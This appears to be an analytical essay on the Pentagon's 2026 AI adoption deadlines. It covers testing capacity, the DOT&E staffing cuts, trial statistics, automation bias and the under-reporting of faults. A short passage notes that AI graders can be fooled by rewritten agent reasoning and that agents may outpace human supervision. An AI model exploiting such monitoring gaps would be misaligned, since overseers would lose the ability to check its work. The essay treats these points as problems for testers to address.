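The memorandum's most quoted judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend, but in a bureaucracy it can also mean that different offices agree with one another. If he meant the second, he was only telling officials not to wait for every office's consent.

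On the first reading, he decides in advance whether testing is worth the delay, a question officials should ask about each system. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of a serious fault that a test would find, and the delay from testing either one does 3 units of harm. If the fault in a document-search tool would do 5 units of harm, the test prevents an expected 0.5 units and is not worth the delay. If the fault in a targeting system would do 200 units, the test prevents an expected 20 and is clearly worth it. Officials who follow a general statement that delay is worse would skip both tests, which is right for the search tool but a serious mistake for the targeting system. They would also have no reason to look at test results, because the results could not change the decision.

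Another part of the memorandum has a more sensible plan for learning. Hegseth wants small teams to give AI to operators, collect their feedback "within days not years" and update the system quickly. The Navy developed carrier aviation and Aegis in similarly short cycles, but it tried each idea on a small scale before going further. The January memorandum sets no stopping point between a first trial and wide use. It relies on operators to notice and report errors, and on managers to act on those reports while competing on speed.

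### One official with several jobs

The under secretary who runs the waiver board also oversees developmental testing across the Pentagon and, since August 2025, has supervised the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which used to report to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes the official reason for the move, which was to carry out the White House's instruction to "drive AI adoption". On its *Organization* web page, the office similarly describes its mission as "accelerating" the adoption of data and AI, and promises to end "bureaucratic inertia".

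One under secretary supervises the office that writes AI test guidance, receives the monthly reports on speed, and leads the board that can excuse a project from the Pentagon's own test rules. This could work well, as Wayne Meyer's control of the whole Aegis system did. An under secretary who cares about testing could insist on good trials and cut the paperwork around them. But if the under secretary is judged mainly on speed, a tester who objects has to appeal to a superior with a stake in the answer, as the Mark 14's critics did. The main protection against this is an independent office such as DOT&E, whose staff Hegseth had already cut.

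### NSPM-11

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for leaving agencies dependent on single suppliers. He also argues that rivals are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

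NSPM-11 orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay". It also orders "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines each of these terms, and a robust system, for example, is one that keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions. A tester could not check that with a few trials in the conditions the supplier expected.

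The 30-day target for new models comes only from Hegseth's memorandum. NSPM-11 has a single 30-day deadline, which is for an agency to tell the White House that it has granted a waiver to keep working with a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to end.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Both describe its emphasis fairly, but NSPM-11 is more careful about testing than the January memorandum. In it, Trump presents assurance as one of four equal pillars and never describes testing as an obstacle. He also requires the Secretary to align Pentagon policies with NSPM-11, so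 a tester who wants more time can now cite the President's memorandum in support.

An official could obey both the speed and testing parts of the order by giving staff a new model for low-risk work at once and keeping it out of targeting until the tests are finished. NSPM-11 allows this but does not require it, and does not specify whether speed or testing comes first when they conflict. In practice, officials will probably prioritize the part their superiors measure. The Pentagon has a date for new models, a monthly ranking and money tied to usage, whereas "rigorous" has no agreed meaning until someone publishes the test methods.

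One clause could help testers a good deal by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wants to stop suppliers from cutting off troops during a war, a concern related to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. But control over updates also lets testers examine a new version before it replaces the one they know. Without that control, a supplier could change a model after testing and invalidate the results. However, a company that finds a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

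NSPM-11 also calls for a national security AI test range, which would address a real shortage. But Trump made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it will exist only if Congress funds it.

### The autonomous-weapons directive and the test methods

Trump gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The current version, from 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software.

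The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a modest revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. There was no public sign by early December that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have done so without an announcement, but a missed deadline seems more likely, because suppliers and allies would normally need to know the new rules. The 2023 version stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

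The directive covers less military AI than its name suggests, because it excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover an AI assistant on GenAI.mil, and it may not cover software that only recommends targets, even if a commander accepts every recommendation. Because the directive is a non-statutory requirement, the Barrier Removal Board could, on a literal reading, waive its rules on testing, although someone more senior would probably make that decision. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement rule into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, the board could no longer waive that rule.

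The second deadline was for standard methods of testing national security AI. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to send the methods to two White House officials for review. Publication comes later and only "where appropriate", because some methods may be classified. It is not publicly clear whether the agencies met the deadline, since they could have done so without the public seeing anything. Until programme offices receive the methods, each has to decide for itself how to test an AI model rigorously, while the 30-day target already applies.

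### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E seven months before the AI memorandum, so the AI deadlines did not cause them. But the cuts affect how many independent testers are available to check the AI systems adopted under those deadlines. The Pentagon estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Hegseth wrote that they would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. In a later letter to Warren, the Pentagon cited an internal review of "redundancies and inefficiencies".

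The cuts could remove some overlap, because each service has its own test agency. But Congress created DOT&E to give a second opinion, as the office did on the Sergeant York. By May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts, according to the lawmakers' letter.

Everyone agrees that the order left DOT&E with 30 civilian posts, but published accounts give three different starting figures.

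| Starting figure | Source | What it counts | Size of the cut to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Military Times and the Office of Senator Warren, both drawing on GAO's review | Authorised civilian posts | 76% |
| 89 | Sum of the units in GAO's staffing table | Authorised civilian posts in the units listed | 66% |
| 82 | Defense News, from a defence official | Civilians employed at the time, besides 12 military staff | 63% |

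The figure of 82 counts people, while 126 and 89 count posts, some of which were probably vacant. GAO's table may show 89 posts rather than 126 because it leaves out the 37 posts in the two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, but this is a guess. The figure of 126 is the better measure of the office Congress had authorised, and 82 is closer to the number of civilians who lost colleagues or jobs. On any of the three counts, the office lost more than three-fifths of its civilian strength.

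The office has since recovered a little. GAO's table shows 45 posts in January 2026, although Military Times dates that figure to September 2025. The cyber unit has 9 posts, compared with 10 before the cuts, while the unit for land and expeditionary warfare has 5, down from 19. One of the abolished directorates handled emerging technologies, where one might have expected the office to keep people who understood AI.

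Hegseth also ended the work of outside analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that stores the Pentagon's raw test data, within seven days. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they had no access to the office's central data for about two months. Some had to take over weapons outside their expertise, and the officers reported a particular gap in electronic warfare. The office's senior deputies had ranked roughly with a two-star general. Hegseth's order abolished their posts and added their duties to those of more junior staff, who will find it harder to tell a general that a weapon is not ready.

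DOT&E's workload also fell, but by less than its staffing. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. With 126 civilian posts, the office had about 2.1 programmes per post, or 3.0 if it really had 89 posts. With 45 posts, it now has 3.8. The load per post has risen by between 30% and 80%, without counting the lost analysts. This measure is rough, since overseeing a bomber takes far more work than overseeing a radio.

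GAO found that some programmes were removed because they had completed their tests, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and some because DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. Dropping a finished or cancelled programme does no harm, but the last reason is more worrying, because an office that has lost most of its staff may decide that oversight is unnecessary when it lacks the people to do it. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 programmes removed, including the Army's new rifle. GAO's figures show a net fall of 92, which would match POGO's count if DOT&E had added seven other programmes.

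DOT&E still oversees few programmes on the faster routes. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but in February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require such oversight.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's judgement that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it reported this as a risk and did not cite a confirmed case of harm.

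They were unlikely to have found one, because they finished only about a year after the cuts and a major weapon takes many years to reach service. A smaller test office also documents fewer faults, so a lack of recorded problems would not be very reassuring. However, the services' own testers may catch most of what DOT&E no longer looks for. Congress asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

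### GAO's audit of responsible AI

DOT&E judges weapons late in their development, while the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy from the design stage. The Pentagon has long argued that the programme speeds up adoption because troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 tasks, such as developing tools and processes for programme offices.

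In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The Pentagon had completed the other 35 in roughly four years, and at that rate it would need about three more to finish. Oliverio's (2026) *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* reported that the division responsible had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while they restructured the Chief Digital and AI Office.

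The council that coordinates this work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a set of generative AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the Pentagon had problems during the gap that they could have discussed at its meetings. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter.

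GAO also asked 10 services and agencies about one AI system each. Nine had created an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so. Seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, while three did not know whether anyone would. Without monitoring, a force has little chance of finding an error that its testers missed. Four had not identified their system's operational risks. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent said that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. These 10 systems, out of at least 378, cannot represent the whole Pentagon.

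The January memorandum changed what "Responsible AI" means. Hegseth uses the phrase to demand models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without a supplier's limits on lawful military uses, and he tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to revise existing AI guidance to match. He argues that a biased model may give commanders false answers and that a private company should not decide which lawful missions they can carry out. Meeting both requirements does not show that a system works, because a model that meets them can still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

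The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. Many of the weaknesses are older than the mandates. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and GAO carried out its survey between June and August 2025, months before the AI memorandum. The audit therefore shows how little of the planned safety work was in place when the 30-day target was introduced, and is not evidence that the target damaged oversight.

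## How much can be learned about an AI system in thirty days?

The 30 days in the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum are long enough to find out whether an AI model often makes a particular mistake. Showing that a serious mistake is rare takes many more trials, and only trials with soldiers can show whether soldiers would notice it.

### Why AI is hard to test

A tester who drives an armoured vehicle up a 30-degree slope can safely assume it will also climb a 25-degree slope. Most testing depends on this sort of reasoning, because nobody can test every case, but it often fails with AI. In machine learning, developers give a model many examples instead of writing rules for it, and a training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers are good. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may have billions of parameters, and hardly any of them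 have a meaning that a tester could check. A model that recognises a missile launcher at noon and at dusk might miss it in mid-afternoon because of a shadow. If most of its training pictures came from deserts, it might also do badly in a forest.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Developers also change AI systems often, which makes it harder to generalise from any one test.

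Language models can give different answers to the same question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each the same online research and customer service tasks five times. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Models that could do a task often failed at it on another attempt, even when the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. Most performed well despite simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

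Newer models did improve in some ways. They were better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules, such as the one requiring them to verify a customer's identity. Both sets of tasks were civilian, so the results are only a rough guide to how a military system would behave.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on multi-stage analytical tasks. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra was fully consistent, either succeeding on all three attempts at a task or failing all three. But on tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 AI agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on about 11% of tasks. These failures recurred across attempts, so they are easy for a tester to find.

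An average score doesn't show whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or sometimes fails at all of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separately counts the tasks that an agent always, sometimes or never completes. Suppose one agent always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and never at the other two, while another has an 80% chance of success at every task. Both average 80%, but if each task is attempted five times, the first agent completes 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, while the second is expected to do so for only about 33%. A commander can use the first agent safely by not giving it the two tasks it fails, but the second could fail at any task.

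A camera that detects missile launchers does one job, but a chatbot may be used both to summarise letters and to check a supply plan, and a good score on one task is weak evidence about the other. The Pentagon also uses models from several suppliers. On 31 August 2026 it announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In May it had increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) complain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that its capacity to evaluate models has not grown to match. If each of the eight companies released a new model every four months, testers would receive two a month on average.

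### How many trials does it take?

Suppose a system has a probability R of succeeding on each trial. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that a system's reliability is at least R must make sure that a system below R would have no more than a 5% chance of passing. They therefore need Rⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

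n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a reliability of 99%, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. They can quickly approximate this number by dividing 3 by the failure rate they will accept.

A system has 12 operating conditions if it has to work by day and night, in clear weather, rain and fog, and in towns and open country. The table shows how many trials testers need to get the same evidence for each condition.

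| Reliability to show | Trials without a failure | Total for 12 conditions | Trials per day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 348 | About 12 |
| 99% | 299 | 3,588 | About 120 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 35,940 | About 1,200 |

How hard it is to run 120 trials a day depends on the kind of trial. A computer that can run and mark one trial a minute would finish all 3,588 in 60 hours. If each trial produces a plan that takes an expert an hour to mark, the test would occupy about 21 experts full-time for the month. Running that many trials with live aircraft in a month would be almost impossible.

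When a model is replaced, testers have to start counting trials again from zero unless they have a good reason to carry over earlier results. If two new models arrived each month, they would need to run about 240 trials every day.

Even a system that is 99.9% reliable, with a tenth of the acceptable failure rate, has less than a 3% chance of getting through all 3,588 trials without a failure. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure in each condition and running 473 trials per condition instead of 299. They should decide how many failures to allow before the test starts, because officials facing a deadline will be tempted to explain a failure away afterwards. The Sergeant York gun met its performance targets in an analysis that excluded some of the trials.

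Repeated deadlines also give weak systems more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a supplier submits ten models in turn, each just below 99% reliable in fog. Each has almost a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### When the number of trials is misleading

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the sample represents real use, and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure.

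Suppose testers use 300 images, made up of ten similar images from each of 30 flights. If the correlation between results from the same flight is 0.5, a standard statistical correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 trials are worth about 55 independent ones, so a test with no failures supports a reliability of roughly 95%, not 99%. A tester in a hurry can easily make the mistake of relying on similar images, since ten images from one flight cost much less than ten flights.

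An unrepresentative sample can be just as misleading. A system might fail in 10% of foggy scenes and 0.1% of clear ones. If 1% of the test scenes are foggy, it would score about 99.8%, but in a region where 20% of scenes are foggy, it would be about 97.9% reliable. An enemy who discovers the weakness can wait for fog, when the system is only 90% reliable.

If a system labels a bus as a missile launcher, everyone can agree that it has failed. But if it summarises an intelligence report and leaves out a caveat, two experts may disagree about whether the summary is wrong or just short. A test's answer key may also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 customer-service tasks in their benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

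Testers increasingly use another AI model to mark the results, which saves a great deal of time. But if the marker misses one failure in five, testers need 373 clean trials instead of 299 to show 99% reliability. The marker may also be inconsistent or easy to fool. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite research in which AI markers changed their verdicts when someone reworded the marking scheme. In another study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a marker's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using AI markers to explore a system's behaviour and decide what to examine next, but not to certify the system.

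### What speeds up testing

The most useful preparation is to build an automated set of tests before a new model arrives. The test data should include examples that no supplier has seen, since a model may do well on familiar questions without being able to answer new ones. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, is building a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Military offices could do the same with their own tasks.

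Regression testing then becomes fairly quick. Because outputs vary, testers should run each task several times on both the old and the new model. If the old model completed a task five times out of five and the new one completes it only twice, performance on that task has probably got worse, even if the new model has a higher average score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses a statistical test that compares these counts task by task, which can detect changes that the average would hide.

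A simulator can run an AI system through thousands of foggy nights in an afternoon. Developers of self-driving cars use simulation after defining the roads, speeds and weather that a car must handle. Richard and colleagues think armed forces could adapt the method, but point out that a battlefield is harder to define in advance and contains an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. A simulator can also share a fault with the system it tests, just as the Navy's depth recorder made the same error as the Mark 14 torpedo.

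Evidence from a similar model can also reduce the work. If a new version closely resembles the old one, testers might decide to count 200 of the old trials in each condition. They would then need only 99 new trials per condition, or 1,188 across all 12, which is about 40 a day. The saving is large, but it depends on a judgement that the versions are similar, and a supplier and a hurried programme manager both have reasons to overstate the similarity. A regression test is a good way to check that judgement.

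Monitoring after release is often the only practical way to measure very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need 29,956 trials without a failure. If troops use the system 100,000 times a day and it fails at that rate, it will produce about ten failures to study on the first day. But someone has to notice and record them, and by then they may have done harm. Monitoring therefore suits a search tool, whose mistakes a user can usually correct, much better than a system that recommends targets.

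| Question | Main method | What a month can show |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new model still do what the old one did? | Automated regression tests | A good answer within days, for the tasks in the test set |
| Does it fail more than 1% of the time in known conditions? | Automated trials on data the supplier has not seen | A good answer if a computer can mark the results reliably |
| Does it fail more than once in 10,000 uses? | Monitoring after release | Very little before release, unless trials are cheap |
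| Does it work with real networks and equipment? | Field trial | The most common faults, but few of the rare ones |
| Do operators notice its errors? | Exercise with deliberate errors | A rough answer for new users |
| Will it still work after an enemy adapts? | Repeated field trials and monitoring | Almost nothing |

### Trials with people

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends revising performance measures as a system is developed, because technical performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. It also suggests that the Pentagon could save time by relaxing some of its safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, since the rules are based on the assumption that a failure may kill a crew.

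A short field trial can still reveal problems and uses that developers did not foresee. In *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) describe adding an AI network sensor to a two-week National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants. The sensor recorded network traffic in a highly compressed form suitable for AI analysis. Problems with the exercise network unexpectedly cut off its data at times, and participants suggested new uses, such as keeping records on satellite links too slow for ordinary logs. The trial did not measure how often the sensor was wrong, and no team depended on it to defend a network.

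People behave differently when they depend on a system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. Richard and colleagues review several decades of research on how people supervise machines. Endsley and Kiris reported in 1995 that people in monitoring roles were slow to detect failures and needed time to understand what was happening before they could step in. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left people less able to recover when the automation failed. In research on people who supervise ships and vehicles remotely, the time available to intervene often mattered more than experience.

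A team can make more errors with a more accurate model if its operators check the output less carefully. Suppose an old model is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch 80% of the mistakes, so two errors get through in every 100 cases. A new model is wrong in only 4% of cases, but its operators catch only 40% of the mistakes, so an average of 2.4 get through. A test of the model alone would show only that its error rate had fallen by more than half.

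Language models may encourage over-trust because they write so fluently. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer to a recommendation that comes with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets. They also worry that operators will distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied and avoid using it. If so, a rushed test would defeat the purpose of the deadline. Asking a system to explain itself does not reliably prevent over-trust, because a plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

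To measure automation bias, testers can insert wrong recommendations into an exercise and count how many the operators catch. If 20 operators each see ten wrong recommendations and catch half of them, the margin of error is at least seven percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. A unit could run such an exercise in a few days if it had the people and scenarios ready before the model arrived.

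New users are often cautious, and Richard and colleagues note that people pay less attention as a system proves reliable in routine work. Over-trust may appear only after months of good results, long after the 30 days have ended. Approval figures may not reveal it, because officers approve more recommendations both when a system improves and when approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues therefore advise units to record when operators reject a recommendation, and why.

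### AI agents

An AI agent is a model with access to tools and memory that takes a series of steps towards a goal. Mistakes can accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time but cannot recover from an error, it completes the task about 82% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because each one starts from the result of the last, so testers need to run the whole task.

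In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that Agent Network would continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The Pentagon also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether current testing methods can fulfil such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that these methods depend on eight assumptions, and that AI agents weaken all of them.

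| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into types and sample each one. | The agent invents its own sequence of actions, and similar actions may have very different consequences. |
| Testers know what information the system will receive. | The agent decides which sources to consult. |
| The connected systems stay the same. | New tools and additional agents can join after certification. |
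| Repeated trials measure a stable process. | Small differences grow from step to step, and memory can carry over between trials. |
| Test results stay valid until someone declares a change. | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same. |
| The goal stays fixed. | The agent reorders its priorities as events develop. |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. | Agents pass one another messages that nobody could specify in advance. |
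| A person can supervise the system. | The agent may act too quickly, or on too many things at once, for a person to follow. |

In one imagined case, an agent keeps a record of nearby ships while naval officers come on and off watch. It stores its own guesses alongside real observations, and the next officer cannot tell them apart. The guesses affect what the agent does next, but nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test. In another imagined case, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the plans are based on different timetables, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them.

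Testers may also struggle to tell whether a group of agents performs well. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Richard and colleagues conclude that present methods cannot support a broad claim, such as that an agent is reliable for command and control. Narrower claims may be possible if the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent performs one advisory role acceptably under stated conditions, that its results vary by no more than a stated amount, or that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine. Testers can also check hard limits. If separate software blocks an agent from reassigning a unit without an officer's approval, they can try to defeat the block, which is a much smaller job than checking every way the agent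 might decide to reassign the unit. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to expire, so that officials have to keep renewing their approval.

Their argument shows a gap in the evidence for agents but does not show that agents usually fail. They inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and ran no trials of their own. They read only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed remedies have not been validated in a military setting. They also left the supervision of agents mostly to future research, although the Pentagon relies heavily on human oversight.

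### What the Pentagon's test guidance covers

The Pentagon has good guidance for simpler AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued for operational and live-fire tests, requires independent test data that developers never see. The data must include unfamiliar examples to check how a system copes with changing conditions. Testers must also evaluate how people and the system work together and what would happen if the system made an error.

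But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes chatbots and most current agents. DOT&E planned to add it once test procedures had matured. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testing also leaves generative AI for later editions. Deferring it was reasonable, but the 30-day target was set before either document covered the models that the target mainly applies to.

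In their June 2026 analysis of the software acquisition route, Lugo and Davis compared their hypothetical AI targeting system with a conventional flight-planning program and rated the official guidance on five subjects. For the targeting system, they gave the top rating, "explicit", only to testing, and only because they included supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office. The route's main instructions offer much less help with a system whose outputs vary. A programme office that misses the supplement may test an AI model as if it were ordinary software, which should give the same answer every time.

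They rated the guidance as only "partial" on data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over a system's life, and human oversight. For example, the rules require monitoring after release but do not define how much a model's performance may decline before someone must retrain or retest it. The flight-planning program had few of these problems, so the weakness seems specific to AI.

The ratings are one analyst's judgements about a hypothetical system, and they cover only the planning stage. Lugo and Davis collected the documents in November 2025, before the January memorandum ordered changes to AI guidance. Still, they identify a danger that matters a great deal under a 30-day target. Without a clear rule for when a changed model needs a new test, a programme office may treat a replacement as a routine software update, and the new model could then reach troops on the basis of its predecessor's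 tests.

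## What happens to error reports under schedule pressure?

Once an AI model is in service, its users are the force's main source of information about faults that testers missed. If a supply sergeant asks an AI assistant how much fuel a convoy needs and the answer is a quarter too low, the sergeant has to notice the mistake and write it down. A help desk then classifies the problem, and a staff officer combines it with hundreds of others in a monthly summary. Finally, an official who could restrict the model or demand a repair has to read the summary and act on it.

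The report can disappear at any of these five steps without anyone lying. A sergeant in a hurry may trust the answer, or correct the figure by hand and move on. The help desk may record the problem as a badly worded question. One dangerous fuel estimate may go unnoticed in a summary that also covers thousands of well-written letters. The official may not have time to reopen a decision before a deadline.

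Small losses at each step compound. If 80% of error reports get through each of the five steps, about 33% lead an official to act. If schedule pressure lowers that rate to 60% at each step, about 8% do.

### Faults that nobody writes down

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study by two retired officers at the US Army War College, examines what Army officers do when they have more required tasks than time. A 2002 count found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish everything required of them while preparing to deploy.

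Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with Pentagon staff who received the units' reports. Officers usually began by insisting that they did not send false reports, but after about 20 minutes they tended to start giving examples of false reports. In one nine-man squad, the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. One captain had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, but believed they would all break down if the unit were ordered to move them.

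Some events never entered the records. In Iraq and Afghanistan, headquarters wanted a set of PowerPoint slides about every contact with the enemy. One senior officer said people had stopped reporting contacts because they thought the slides were useless and did not want the trouble. If soldiers left enemy contacts unreported to avoid making slides, they will probably also leave a chatbot's wrong answers unreported when the form is long.

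But the same officers took great care over some reports. One said that requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate because everyone knew what they were for. This suggests that busy units mostly neglect the reports that seem to have no effect. Users might keep filling in an AI error form under a tight deadline if they saw their reports lead to repairs.

Wong and Gerras did not conduct a survey, so they cannot say how common false reporting is. Most of their examples concern training and paperwork, and the pressure came from too many requirements, not from a deadline to adopt a technology. Researchers at the same college had already found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" in 1970. An AI mandate would add its own training and monthly reports to the existing requirements.

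In the Navy, faults went unrecorded for less deliberate reasons. In 2017, American warships in the Western Pacific had three collisions and one grounding, which killed 17 sailors in total. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) was a 60-day study of these accidents and the conditions behind them. On the cruiser USS *Lake Champlain*, nobody had kept the log of nearby vessels for several days before the ship collided with a fishing boat, though some sailors believed their watch was keeping it.

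Reviewers also spoke to sailors who operated the Navy's newer computerised bridges. Their screens were so crowded with fault messages that the sailors found them hard to interpret, and over time they came to see the faults as normal. A crew in that position may not notice a new fault, let alone report it.

Users can also report a fault that does not exist. Shortly before the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a merchant ship, the sailor at the helm announced that the steering had failed. The crew had accidentally transferred steering control to another console. An engineer who looked only for a broken part would have found nothing and might have closed the report, although the confusing controls were a real problem. Users will often misdiagnose AI errors in the same way, because a bad result may come from the model, the question or the way the user read the answer.

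### Records that change on the way up

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its engines to fly like an aeroplane. In 2000 two Marine Ospreys crashed, killing 23 Marines, while the Navy was considering whether to begin full-rate production. On 20 December, nine days after the second crash, the only squadron flying the Marine version began falsifying maintenance and readiness records.

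In January 2001, someone claiming to be a mechanic in the Osprey squadron sent an anonymous letter and a secret recording to the Secretary of the Navy's office. CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001) quotes the recording, in which the squadron's commander told Marines that they needed to "lie or manipulate the data" because "this program is in jeopardy".

The Pentagon's inspector general assigned up to 60 people to the case for six months. They conducted more than 700 interviews and examined about 3,000 maintenance documents and other reports. The DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001) explains that the Osprey commander had felt pressure from superiors to raise the readiness figures and improve the chances of a favourable production decision. But the Associated Press' *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001) reports that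 investigators found no evidence that anyone more senior had ordered or suggested the falsification. A leader who sets an ambitious target may therefore get false figures without asking for them or knowing that they are false.

The investigators confirmed only about three weeks of false records, compared with the more than two years alleged in the letter. They also concluded that the false records had not contributed to either crash, since both happened earlier. The records put no crews at immediate risk because the Pentagon had grounded all Ospreys after the second crash, but they could have misled the officials deciding whether to buy hundreds more aircraft.

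The commander and his immediate superior received letters of reprimand, the superior because he should have known about the false records. Barisic, an Associated Press reporter, wrote that the Marines had found three officers liable and cleared five.

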